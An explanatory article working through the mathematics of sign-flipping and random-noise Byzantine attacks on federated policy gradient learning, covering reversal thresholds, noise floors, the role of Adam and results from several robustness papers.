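# Sign-flipping and random-noise attacks on federated policy gradient learning

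## How agents train a policy together, and what a faulty agent can send

In federated policy gradient learning, several machines train one decision-making policy together without sharing the raw records of their experience. The method combines reinforcement learning with federated learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error, acting, collecting rewards and shifting towards the behaviour that earned more. Federated learning spreads training over many machines, each of which keeps its data and sends a central server only the result of a computation on that data. The server cannot check these results. Researchers commonly test defences against faulty machines with two simple attacks. In a sign-flipping attack, a faulty machine multiplies its result by a negative factor before sending it. In a random-noise attack, it adds random noise to the result or sends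 a random vector instead.

The arrangement is worth its drawbacks because experience is hard to collect. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals that want a policy for clinical decisions. Each hospital has records only of its own admissions, and it may not share them. A more recent paper, *Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* (2026), applies federated policy gradients to services in low-altitude airspace and compares a method that filters the incoming gradients with one that combines them unfiltered.

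### One training round

The system has $K$ agents and one server. Each agent runs the same policy in its own copy of the environment. At every step, the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. In CartPole, a standard beginner's task, the state describes a cart with a pole hinged on top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $\theta$ is its parameters, usually the weights of a neural network.

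A trajectory $\tau$ records the states, actions and rewards from one run of $H$ steps. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_h \gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agents train the policy to increase its expected return, $J(\theta)$. The policy gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ points in the direction in parameter space in which $J$ rises fastest.

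Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, describe essentially the same round as Fan and colleagues:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters $\theta$.
2. Each agent $k$ runs that policy for a batch of $B$ trajectories and computes from them an estimate $g_k$ of the policy gradient.
3. Each agent sends $g_k$ to the server. The trajectories stay at home.
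4. The server combines the $K$ vectors by an aggregation rule and takes a step uphill.

With the simplest aggregation rule, the mean, the last step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Then the next round begins.

In some systems, agents do more computation between messages. Ma and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, study a version where agents train locally for several steps and send whole updated policies, which saves communication. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026), each local power network uploads the change in a shared part of its model, along with its recent average reward and a detection-quality score. The server's difficulty is much the same in these variants, since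 it still receives results without observing how the agents computed them.

### The gradient estimate

No agent can compute $\nabla J(\theta)$ exactly, because that would mean averaging over every trajectory the policy might produce. The classic estimator, REINFORCE, uses the $B$ trajectories at hand:

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h^i|s_h^i)\right]\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h^i,a_h^i) - b\right].$$

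The first bracket is a vector that gives the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make the actions of run $i$ more probable. The second is a number, the return of that run minus a constant baseline $b$. Each run's term therefore moves the policy towards that run's actions if the return was above the baseline, and away from them if it was below. The environment's dynamics do not appear in the formula because they do not depend on $\theta$, so an agent can learn without a model of them.

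GPOMDP, the other common estimator, credits each reward only to the actions taken up to that moment, since later actions could not have caused it. The name comes from *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001), whose algorithm gives a biased estimate of the gradient of the long-run average reward. The federated papers use an unbiased version for runs of fixed length.

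### Why an honest estimate is hard to recognise

These estimates are very noisy because one lucky or unlucky run multiplies a whole sum of $H$ terms, so two honest agents with identical policies can send quite different vectors. Averaging reduces this noise, which is much of the reason to federate. The mean of $K$ independent estimates has $1/K$ of the variance of a single one. But the spread among honest vectors also makes a bad vector harder to detect. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that perturbations small enough to pass for ordinary gradient noise in any one round can add up over many rounds to lasting damage.

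Papers describe the spread by a constant $\sigma$, but define it differently. Fan and colleagues require every single-trajectory estimate to lie within $\sigma$ of the true gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues require only that the average squared distance stay below $\sigma^2$, a weaker condition that allows an occasional estimate far from the true gradient.

In reinforcement learning, a bad update also affects the data used for the next one, because the agents collect each new batch of trajectories with the updated policy. This doesn't happen when a program learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures. Suppose a corrupted update turns a clumsy walking robot into one that falls over at once. In the next round, all the honest agents will accurately record falls, so their data will contain little information about how to walk.

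The objective $J$ is also typically non-concave, so it can have many peaks, saddles and flat stretches. Most convergence theorems in the field therefore guarantee only a stationary point, a parameter setting where the true gradient is close to zero. The usual formal target is $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \le \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. A policy can meet that target and still be poor, for instance because every small change to it earns equally little. Fang and colleagues list two aims for an attacker: to stop the shared policy from converging, or to steer it to a bad optimum. A theorem about stationary points addresses the first aim much better than the second. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about the best achievable return under additional assumptions, including one about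 how well the chosen family of policies can fit the problem.

### One bad vector, and the Byzantine model

The simple mean has no protection against a single large input. Take ten agents and a gradient with only one coordinate:

- All ten send 1, and the mean is 1.
- Nine send 1 and the tenth sends −109, and the mean is (9 − 109)/10 = −10.

The policy now takes a step ten times as long in the wrong direction. The tenth agent can make the mean equal any vector $U$, not just −10, by sending $K \cdot U$ minus the sum of the other vectors. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove the same for every weighted sum in which all the weights are non-zero, so reweighting the agents in advance does not help. The tenth agent must know what the others sent to hit an exact target, but it needs only a large vector to ruin the update. With a vector as small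 as −1, the mean would have been 0.8 and the policy would still have moved uphill, only a little more slowly.

A Byzantine agent is one that may send anything. The name comes from a 1982 problem in distributed computing, in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. In the federated setting, $f$ of the $K$ agents are Byzantine, a share $\alpha = f/K$, and the rest follow the protocol. The model makes no assumption about causes, so a stalled process, a broken sensor and a paid saboteur all count. In the version of Blanchard and colleagues, Byzantine agents also know the aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest agents propose, and they can collude. Few faulty agents in practice know that much, but a guarantee proved under such a pessimistic model does not depend on guessing what will go wrong.

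Versions of the model differ on whether the same agents are Byzantine in every round. Fan and colleagues let an agent be Byzantine in some rounds and honest in others, and their server cannot track any agent's past messages. Karimireddy and colleagues fix the set of Byzantine agents from the start, because under their noise assumption no algorithm can reach the optimum if that set can change each round.

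Nearly all of this work assumes $\alpha < 1/2$. To see why, suppose that five of ten agents send $v$ and the other five send $-v$. The server receives the same messages whichever group is faulty, so it cannot tell from the messages alone which group to believe. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, note that the learning error can then be arbitrarily large. With an honest majority, the server can limit the effect of faulty messages. For example, when $K > 2f$, the median of $K$ numbers always lies between two honest values, whatever the other $f$ numbers are.

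One half is a theoretical limit, though, and training can fail with a much smaller share of faulty agents. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) reports an experiment with ten honest workers, each holding images of a different handwritten digit, and one to nine Byzantine workers that flipped signs. Training with several well-known robust rules broke down before a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. Honest gradients from such different data differ so much that a faulty one no longer stands out. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every agent an identical copy of the environment, which they name as a limitation of their work. The hospitals in their own example would have the problem, since two hospitals rarely treat the same mix of patients.

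In each round, the server has the parameters it broadcast and the $K$ vectors the agents sent back. It does not have the trajectories, rewards or actions, and it isn't told whether any agents are Byzantine. Most papers assume that the server is trustworthy. Fan and colleagues also let it collect its own trajectories in a copy of the environment. Ganesh and colleagues object that federated learning does not generally allow this.

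### Corrupting the message and corrupting the data

A faulty agent can tamper with its vector just before sending it, as in sign flipping and random noise, or it can apply the correct formula to false data. In a random-action attack, the agent ignores the policy it received, acts at random in the environment, and computes its gradient from the resulting trajectories. REINFORCE requires actions sampled from the policy, so the estimate is biased. With positive returns and no baseline, it tends to make randomly chosen actions more probable, which moves the shared policy back towards acting at random.

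An attacker can corrupt rewards and observations in the same way. Ma and Etesami imagine one who buys a participating device and feeds false signals to its sensors. This attacker needs no access to the training software, which makes the threat more plausible than a fully Byzantine one.

Fang and colleagues distinguish model poisoning, in which an agent corrupts the message it sends, from data poisoning, in which it corrupts only its data. The Byzantine model covers both, because a Byzantine agent can directly send any vector that false data can produce. It can also send vectors that false data cannot produce. Fan and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and that the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ has length at most $G$. Under these assumptions, REINFORCE cannot output a vector longer than $HG(R+|b|)/(1-\gamma)$, whichever actions it is given. An agent can exceed this limit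 only by corrupting its message, which can then have any length.

Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that planning for arbitrary vectors is reasonable even if false data are the realistic danger. For a broad class of learning problems, the best error achievable against Byzantine agents matches, up to constant factors, the error that data poisoning already makes unavoidable. But every stationary point in these problems must be a global optimum, which is generally not true of policy gradient objectives. The result is therefore encouraging but not conclusive for federated policy learning.

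False data can do serious harm even when the resulting message is bounded, and how much seems to depend heavily on the task. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024), which studies agents that train without a server, finds that on simple tasks such as CartPole even undefended agents often withstand random actions, noisy rewards and rewards with randomly flipped signs. Its experiments therefore add a stronger test, in which Byzantine agents send noise instead of a gradient. But on HalfCheetah, a harder task in which a simulated body learns to run, Fan and colleagues found that random-action agents stopped the undefended methods from learning at all.

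Fan and colleagues introduced random noise, random action and sign flipping to federated policy gradient work as a set of tests. They used random action to represent hardware failure and sign flipping to represent a deliberate attack on the direction of the update. In their random-noise test, the Byzantine agent sends a random vector in place of its gradient. Ganesh and colleagues reuse all three tests. Fang and colleagues reuse random action and random noise, alongside attacks designed to do more damage. In their version of random noise, the agent sends a Gaussian vector in place of its gradient.

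## Sign flipping: when the average update turns around

A sign-flipping agent computes its gradient estimate $g_k$ correctly and then sends $-c\,g_k$, where $c$ is a positive number. With $c=1$, the message has the correct length but points in the opposite direction. A larger $c$ also makes it longer. The agent doesn't need to know anything about the other agents or the aggregation rule. A programmer could even build a sign-flipping agent with $c=1 $ by accident, by confusing the gradient of a loss, which should be minimized, with the gradient of a return, which should be maximized.

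### From supervised learning to policy gradients

The attack comes from distributed supervised learning, in which many machines, usually called workers, train one model on labelled examples such as pictures of digits. In that setting, the server steps against the gradient of an error rather than along the gradient of a return, but flipping signs has the same effect on the average update.

By 2017, experimenters were testing attackers that had a good estimate of the true gradient and sent its opposite, multiplied by a large factor. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) called this a "reversed gradient" adversary and wrote the attack as $-cg$. Its experiments set $c=100$ and picked one, three or five of 45 machines at random in each round as attackers. Ordinary averaging could fail with a single attacker. The paper's defence has several machines compute the same gradients so that the server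 can take a majority vote. This is hard to do with federated agents, because each computes its gradient from data that it is not allowed to share.

Later that year, Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) used the name "sign-flipping attacks" in *RSA*. In their tests, 4 or 8 of 20 workers multiplied their messages by −4. *Zeno++* (2019) uses a factor of −10 and credits the "sign-flipping" attack to another 2018 paper, by Damaskinos and colleagues, so Li, Xu and colleagues may not have been the first to use the name.

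Many papers on supervised learning just negate the gradient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) both credit this version to Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who tested it in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020). It remains a standard test, and *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) includes it as "bit/sign flipping". *SignSGD with Federated Defense* (2024) studies a related attack on systems whose workers send only the sign of each gradient coordinate, as one bit. The attacker cannot exaggerate the gradient's length in these systems, so inverting the signs is equivalent to $c=1$. The paper also describes a randomised version, which flips each sign with probability $r$.

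Fan and colleagues adapted the test to policy gradients, using $c=2.5$ and making three of ten agents Byzantine. These papers use different names for the attack, and their factors range from 1 to 100. An undefended server can learn under some of these factors but not others.

### The reversal threshold

The effect on the simple mean follows directly from the definition. The derivation assumes that all agents have identical environments, that every estimate is correct on average before any flipping, and that all Byzantine agents use the same $c$. Write $g$ for the true gradient at the current policy. The honest agents make up a share $1-\alpha$ and send $g$ on average. The Byzantine agents make up a share $\alpha$ and send $-cg$ on average. The expected mean is therefore

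$$(1-\alpha)\,g+\alpha\,(-c\,g)=\bigl(1-\alpha(1+c)\bigr)\,g .$$

The multiplier $m=1-\alpha(1+c)$ describes the whole effect on the expected update. It equals 1 without an attack. Between 0 and 1, the update still points uphill but is shorter. Below 0, it points downhill, and this happens once

$$c>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of honest agents divided by the number of Byzantine ones. Each Byzantine agent must outweigh its share of the honest agents, which it can always do by choosing a large enough $c$.

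With three attackers in ten, the threshold is 7/3, or about 2.33. Fan and colleagues' factor of 2.5 is just above it, so the expected update is $-0.05\,g$. With two attackers in ten, the threshold would be 4 and the same factor would give an expected update of $0.3\,g$. The policy would still improve on average, but at less than a third of the normal rate.

The supervised experiments cover a wider range. Chen and colleagues used 45 machines, so a single attacker needs a factor above 44 to reverse the mean. They used 100, which gives an average update of about $-1.24\,g$, longer than the honest one. In the milder test of Li and colleagues, 4 of 20 workers flipped their gradients and scaled them by 4, just enough to make the expected update zero. With 8 of 20, it is $-g$. Ordinary averaging failed in both tests, so an attacker can stop learning without reversing the average update.

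Plain negation ($c=1$) is much weaker. The multiplier is then $1-2\alpha$, which stays positive as long as the Byzantine agents are a minority. With three attackers in ten, the average update is $0.4\,g$, and with four it is $0.2\,g$. Without noise, the server could compensate by multiplying its step size by 2.5 or 5, respectively. A defence tested with $c=1$ therefore faces a weaker threat to the mean than one tested with $c=2.5$ and the same number of attackers.

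However, a small $c$ helps the attacker by making the message harder to recognise. A vector 100 times as long as all the others is easy to spot, but a negated gradient has the same length as an honest one.

### What noise adds

The calculation so far concerns averages. In practice each estimate has random error, and a Byzantine agent multiplies its error by $-c$ along with its gradient. Suppose that, in one coordinate of the gradient, every estimate has standard deviation $s$ before flipping and that the errors of different agents are independent. The mean of $K$ messages then has standard deviation

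$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha c^2}{K}} .$$

This is about $0.32\,s$ for ten honest agents and about $0.51\,s$ with three sign-flippers and $c=2.5$. The noise grows by 60 per cent, while the signal shrinks to a twentieth of its size and changes sign.

The two effects can be combined by asking how many honest agents, working without any attackers, would give an equally reliable estimate. Reliability here means the ratio of signal to noise, and for $n$ honest agents the square of that ratio grows in proportion to $n$. The equivalent number is therefore $K m^2/(1-\alpha+\alpha c^2)$. For ten agents and $c=2.5$:

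| Byzantine agents | Expected mean | Noise in the mean | Equivalent honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $g$ | $0.32\,s$ | 10 |
| 1 | $0.65\,g$ | $0.39\,s$ | 2.8 |
| 2 | $0.30\,g$ | $0.45\,s$ | 0.4 |
| 3 | $-0.05\,g$ | $0.51\,s$ | none: reversed |
| 4 | $-0.40\,g$ | $0.56\,s$ | none: reversed |

Two attackers do not reverse the mean, but they leave the group with a less reliable estimate than one honest agent could compute alone, so an honest agent would do better to leave the federation. Plain negation ($c=1$) can have the same result. It leaves the size of the noise unchanged, and with three attackers among ten agents, the group's estimate is as reliable as that of 1.6 honest agents. With four attackers, the equivalent falls to 0.4, and the group would need 25 times as many trajectories to restore the reliability it had without an attack. Longer steps would not help, because they enlarge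 the noise as much as the signal.

This may be why plain negation does damage in experiments even though attackers in the minority can't use it to reverse the mean. Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that it significantly lowered test accuracy when the server excluded no one, and that two well-known robust rules did no better than the simple mean.

Noise can hide a flipped sign. Zeno, an earlier defence, checks each gradient against a small sample of data. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that with ten examples in the sample, it is statistically impossible to tell whether a gradient's sign has changed. Their method adds up each worker's gradients over many rounds, so that random errors partly cancel and a persistent reversal builds up. In one of their image-recognition tests, after 150 rounds, the honest workers' totals were at most 6.9 from a central reference total, while a flipping worker's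 could be more than 11 away. The server must record which worker sent each gradient to compute these totals, and Fan and colleagues assume that it cannot.

Noise also limits how quickly a reversed mean can worsen the policy. Over $n$ rounds, the signal adds up to $-0.05\,n\,g$, while the noise grows as $0.51\sqrt{n}\,s$. The signal overtakes the noise after roughly $100\,(s/g)^2$ rounds. That takes about 100 rounds if one agent's noise is as large as the gradient, and more than 900 if it is three times as large. Fan and colleagues' CartPole runs stop at 5,000 trajectories, with 16 per round for the simplest undefended method. If the limit counts each agent's own trajectories, a run lasts about 310 rounds, which is too short for the reversal to stand out at the higher noise level.

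### Why the optimiser matters

A plain gradient step is proportional to the gradient. Under the attack with $c=2.5$ and three attackers, the expected step is $-0.05\,\eta g$, so twenty such steps undo one honest step. Training almost stalls in systems that use plain gradient steps, but many systems do not.

Ganesh and colleagues use a normalised step. Their server combines the incoming vectors into one vector $d$ and moves the parameters by

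$$\gamma_t\,\frac{d}{\|d\|},$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the step size in round $t$, not the discount factor. Dividing by the length of $d$ discards all information about how long it was. If $d$ were a noise-free mean of $-0.05\,g$, the server would take a full-sized step straight downhill, exactly as if every agent had sent $-g$. Ganesh and colleagues obtain $d$ from a robust aggregation rule, so this happens only if the rule lets the reversal through.

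Fan and colleagues use Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter separately, for every method they compare. Adam keeps a running average of a parameter's recent gradients and another of their squares. It then moves the parameter by

$$\eta\cdot\frac{\text{average gradient}}{\sqrt{\text{average squared gradient}}},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes twenty times smaller, the top and the bottom of the fraction both become twenty times smaller, and the step stays the same. Without noise, Adam therefore also turns $-0.05\,g$ into full-sized steps downhill.

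With noise, the bottom of the fraction contains the noise as well as the signal. Suppose that the gradient and the noise level stay roughly constant over many rounds. If $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the mean, the average Adam step in one coordinate is then approximately

$$\eta\,\frac{m\,g}{\sqrt{m^2g^2+\nu^2}} .$$

The table below applies this formula to ten agents, three of them sign-flippers with $c=2.5$, for a coordinate where $g$ is positive. It gives plain steps in units of $\eta g$ and Adam steps in units of $\eta$.

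| Noise in one agent's estimate | Plain step, attacked | Adam step, no attack | Adam step, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.05 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| $s=0.1\,g$ | −0.05 | 1.00 | −0.70 |
| $s=g$ | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| $s=3\,g$ | −0.05 | 0.73 | −0.03 |

The danger from Adam therefore depends on how noisy the gradient estimates are. When they are very accurate, Adam turns a near-stall into rapid unlearning. When they are as noisy as policy gradient estimates typically are, the average movement downhill is slow again, but Adam also rescales the noise, so the parameters keep moving, mostly at random. Roughly the same figures hold for a normalised step in a model with many parameters if $g$ is the length of the whole gradient and $s$ is the typical length of the whole error.

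Fan and colleagues report that their two undefended methods could not learn CartPole or LunarLander at all under this attack. The arithmetic suggests that this was more because the signal was lost than because it was reversed, but the experiment does not separate the two effects. Repeating it with $c=2.2$ would help, because the expected mean would then be $+0.04\,g$ with almost the same noise. If the undefended methods still failed, that would suggest that the sign of the small remaining mean hardly matters.

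An attacker that knows what the honest agents sent can keep noise from hiding the reversal. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* also tests inner product manipulation, in which every Byzantine worker sends the average of the honest vectors multiplied by $-z$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* uses a version that starts from an estimate of the true gradient. The reversal threshold for $z$ is the same as for $c$, but the simple mean now equals $1-\alpha(1+z)$ times the honest average, noise included, so the noise shrinks with the signal. With $z=2.5$, three attackers in ten and $s=g$, the formula above gives an average Adam step of about −0.94, compared with −0.10 for sign flipping.

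### Why smaller steps do not help

When training is unstable, the usual remedy is to reduce the step size. This works against noise but not against a reversed mean. Suppose that $J$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, as it does under Fan and colleagues' assumptions. If the server takes a plain step $\eta u$, where $u$ is the mean it received, then

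$$\mathbb{E}[\text{change in } J]\;\le\;\eta\,m\,\|g\|^2+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2 .$$

The last term contains the noise and shrinks with the square of $\eta$, so for small steps the term with $m$ determines whether the expected return rises or falls. If $m$ is negative and $g$ is not zero, a small enough step makes the return fall. If $m$ is positive, a matching lower bound guarantees that a small enough step makes it rise. Collecting more trajectories per round does not help against a reversed mean, because it reduces $s$ without changing $m$, so the return falls more reliably. If the reversal were detected, the server could step in the opposite direction, but doing so in a round without an attack would reverse a correct update.

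The server needs an aggregation rule whose output still points uphill. Blanchard and colleagues include this in their definition of resilience, which requires the inner product of the expected output with $g$ to be positive whatever the Byzantine workers send. For the simple mean under sign flipping, this inner product is $m\|g\|^2$, which becomes negative at the reversal threshold.

### Near a stationary point

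Sign flipping shifts the expected mean by $-\alpha(1+c)\,g$, which shrinks with the gradient. As the policy approaches a stationary point, the systematic part of both the attackers' and the honest messages vanishes. If $m$ is positive, training with small plain steps heads for the same stationary points as it would without the attack, but more slowly and with more noise. If $m$ is negative, the stationary points are the same, but the policy moves away from peaks and towards troughs. A policy that starts close to a peak drifts off slowly at first, because the gradient there is small, and faster as the slope grows.

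An attack that sends a fixed vector does not fade in this way, because its contribution stays the same however small the true gradient becomes. It can therefore move the point at which training settles. Chen and colleagues also tested an attack of this kind, a "constant adversary" that sends −100 in every coordinate. The damage still depends on the model. When Li and colleagues had Byzantine workers send 100 in every coordinate, ordinary averaging still worked because of the special structure of their classifier.

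Whether sign flipping fades also depends on the agents having identical environments. If the environments differ, the honest agents' average gradient can be zero even when their individual gradients are not, for example when a policy change would help one hospital's patients but harm another's. A sign-flipping agent then still has a nonzero gradient to reverse, and by reversing it can shift the point where training converges.

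When the agents' environments are identical, a sign-flipping agent at the stationary point sends only amplified noise. With $c=2.5$, its vector averages zero and varies 2.5 times as much as an honest estimate.

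## Random noise: slower learning and a floor on accuracy

A random-noise agent sends noise from the first round, regardless of the current policy. Zero-mean noise slows training and, with a fixed step size, keeps the policy from settling at a maximum, but it cannot make the expected update point toward lower return. The harm depends on how large the noise is and how the agent uses it, and papers use the same name for different attacks.

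### One name, several attacks

Noise added to a gradient resembles the effect of a bad sensor or a poor connection. Honest agents sometimes add it on purpose, because noisy gradients reveal less about private data. Unlike a random vector sent in place of the gradient, which contains nothing useful, a noisy message still contains the gradient.

Tests in federated policy gradient work mostly use replacement. Fan and colleagues write that each Byzantine agent "sends a random vector to the server", but neither their paper nor its appendices give the vector's distribution or scale. The example command for repeating the test selects the attack by name without setting its size, so readers have to look for the numbers in the released code. Fang and colleagues credit the attack to that paper but specify Gaussian noise, which the original does not. Their default test has 9 malicious agents among 30.

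The noise test in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, called LargeNoise, also uses replacement. The paper's main text explains why the variance has to be large but gives no value. It describes the attacks in earlier work, apparently those of Fan and colleagues, as changes to an agent's actions or rewards, but the earlier paper, which shares an author with this one, applies the noise and the sign flip directly to the message.

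False rewards affect an agent's message only through the gradient estimator. If an agent adds zero-mean noise to its rewards, independently of its actions, the expected REINFORCE gradient is unchanged, so the agent in effect sends a correct gradient plus noise. If it instead flips the sign of each reward with probability $r$, its expected message is $(1-2r)\,g$, where $g$ is the correct expected gradient. At $r=1/2$ this is zero, as it is for a zero-mean random vector, but the message's length cannot exceed the estimator's usual limit. This may partly explain why undefended agents often withstood such attacks on CartPole.

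### Noise in the mean

Let every honest message equal $g$ plus an independent error with mean zero and mean squared length $\sigma^2$. Each Byzantine agent draws its own independent noise vector, with mean zero and mean squared length $S^2$. The simple mean of the $K$ messages then has these properties:

| Attack | Expected mean | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the gradient | $g$ | $(\sigma^2+\alpha S^2)/K$ |
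| Random vector sent instead | $(1-\alpha)\,g$ | $[(1-\alpha)\sigma^2+\alpha S^2]/K$ |

The expected update points uphill in both cases. Replacement shortens it because a share $\alpha$ of the agents contributes no gradient.

If three of ten agents are attackers that send random vectors, the expected mean is $0.7\,g$, and the attackers add noise with a typical length of about $0.17\,S$ to the mean. The noise is therefore as long as the signal when $S$ is about four times the length of $g$. If the attackers instead add noise to correct gradients, $S$ has to be nearly six times the length of $g$.

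These figures hold when the attackers' noise vectors are independent and so partly cancel. Colluding attackers can prevent this by all sending the same random vector, which increases their noise's contribution to the variance by a factor of $f$, from $\alpha S^2/K$ to $\alpha^2S^2$.

The equivalent number of honest agents, defined as for sign flipping, is $K(1-\alpha)^2/(1-\alpha+\alpha S^2/\sigma^2)$ for random vectors and $K/(1+\alpha S^2/\sigma^2)$ for added noise. With three attackers in ten:

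| Size of the noise | Equivalent honest agents, noise added | Equivalent honest agents, random vector instead |
|---|---|---|
| $S=\sigma$ | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| $S=2\sigma$ | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| $S=4\sigma$ | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| $S=10\sigma$ | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The formula can be used to estimate the noise scale missing from Fan and colleagues' test. They report that with three Byzantine agents among ten, the undefended methods did worse than one agent training alone. For random vectors, the formula predicts this once $S$ exceeds about $3.7\,\sigma$, so their noise was probably several times as large as an honest agent's error. The estimate is rough because the gradient and the errors change during training, and because they report the comparison for all three attacks together.

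### Where the floor comes from

The standard analysis of gradient methods starts from the smoothness of $J$, as does the convergence proof of Fan and colleagues. Smoothness with constant $L$ guarantees that a step $\eta u$ satisfies

$$J(\theta+\eta u)\;\ge\;J(\theta)+\eta\,\langle g,u\rangle-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\|u\|^2 .$$

Let $u$ be the received mean, with expected value $m\,g$ and variance $V$. Here $m$ is 1 for added noise and $1-\alpha$ for random vectors. Averaging over the noise, and assuming a step small enough that $\eta L m\le 1$, gives

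$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta+\eta u)]-J(\theta)\;\ge\;\frac{\eta m}{2}\|g\|^2-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}V .$$

The first term on the right is the gain from following the gradient, and the second is the possible loss from moving at random. Early in training, the gradient is usually large and the gain exceeds the possible loss. As the policy nears a stationary point, the gain shrinks while the possible loss stays the same. The inequality guarantees no improvement once $\|g\|^2$ falls below $L\eta V/m$.

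Adding up the inequality over $T$ rounds limits the average squared gradient during training:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\,(J^*-J_0)}{m\,\eta\,T}+\frac{L\,\eta\,V}{m},$$

where $g_t$ is the true gradient in round $t$, $J_0$ is the expected return at the start and $J^*$ is the highest possible one. The first term disappears as $T$ grows. The second does not, and it is the floor. For random vectors it equals

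$$\frac{L\eta}{K}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,S^2\right).$$

Ten honest agents have a floor too, $L\eta\sigma^2/K$, because their own estimates are noisy. Three attackers with $S=4\sigma$ raise it almost eightfold.

The result is only an upper limit, but training does not do much better on a simple peak. If $J$ is quadratic with curvature $L$ in every direction and the steps are small, the squared gradient settles at about half the limit. The policy keeps moving around the peak because the attackers' noise is as large there as anywhere else.

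In other methods, the floor depends on different quantities. The convergence theorem of Fan and colleagues has three error terms. Two of them remain however many rounds the agents train, but they shrink when the agents collect larger batches. The server in this method reuses each combined gradient for several steps, so the proof has to account for the error in that gradient at every step.

### Outlasting the noise

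Halving the step size halves the floor, but the initial climb takes twice as many rounds. For a target of $\|g\|^2\le\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ small, a step size proportional to $\epsilon$ best meets the limit above, and the number of rounds grows as $V/(m^2\epsilon^2)$. Compared with training on ten honest agents, the number of rounds rises by a factor of ten divided by the equivalent number of honest agents. Three attackers sending random vectors with $S=4\sigma$ therefore make training about eleven times as long. The policy still reaches the target, which it never does when the mean is reversed.

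Larger batches help much less under attack because they reduce $\sigma^2$ but not $S^2$. At $S=4\sigma$, the attackers cause 87 per cent of the variance, so doubling the number of trajectories per round lowers the total variance by only about 6 per cent. Recruiting more honest agents works better because, if the number of attackers stays at $f$, their contribution to the variance is $fS^2/K^2$, which falls with the square of $K$.

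The attacker chooses $S$, however, and once the noise dominates, doubling $S$ roughly quadruples the number of rounds. The attacker can also draw from a distribution without a finite variance, such as the Cauchy distribution, and then no value of $V$ fits the calculation. Extreme values are so common in the Cauchy distribution that the average of many independent draws is as widely scattered as a single draw.

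In policy learning, one huge random step can also make the network pick the same action almost every time. The agents then rarely try other actions, and their estimated gradients are close to zero however bad the policy is. A low squared gradient after a noise attack therefore doesn't prove that the policy has recovered.

Adam prevents jumps of this kind because, when noise is heavy and steady in size, it moves each parameter by roughly $\eta$ per round, however large the noise is. Fan and colleagues set $\eta=0.001$ for CartPole. Over a run of about 310 rounds, random steps of that size add up to a shift of about 0.02 per parameter, compared with 0.31 if every step went in the same direction. Heavy zero-mean noise would therefore stall learning on their undefended server more than it would damage the policy.

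The average progress also falls more gently than $S^2$ suggests. If an honest agent's error in some coordinate is as large as the gradient, and three of ten agents are attackers sending noise 10 times as large, the average Adam step in that coordinate is still about 0.37 of its full size. With noise 100 times as large, it is 0.04. Fan and colleagues do not list random noise among the attacks that stopped the undefended methods from learning at all, so their noise was probably not overwhelming, even if it made ten agents less useful than one.

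### Noise grows with the number of parameters

Programmers usually set the size of noise by its standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate. The floor depends on the length of the whole vector. Squared lengths add up over the $d$ coordinates, so

$$S=s\sqrt d .$$

The CartPole policy of Fan and colleagues is a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and two outputs, which gives it 386 weights and biases. The length of the noise vector is therefore about 20 times $s$. With three attackers in ten, the noise is as large as the signal when $s$ is only a fifth of the length of the whole gradient.

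Their LunarLander network has hidden layers of 64 units. With eight inputs and four actions, it has 4,996 parameters, which raises the factor to about 71. The same $s$ therefore contributes 13 times as much to the variance as it does on CartPole. Two experiments with identical noise settings can test very different amounts of total noise if their networks differ in size.

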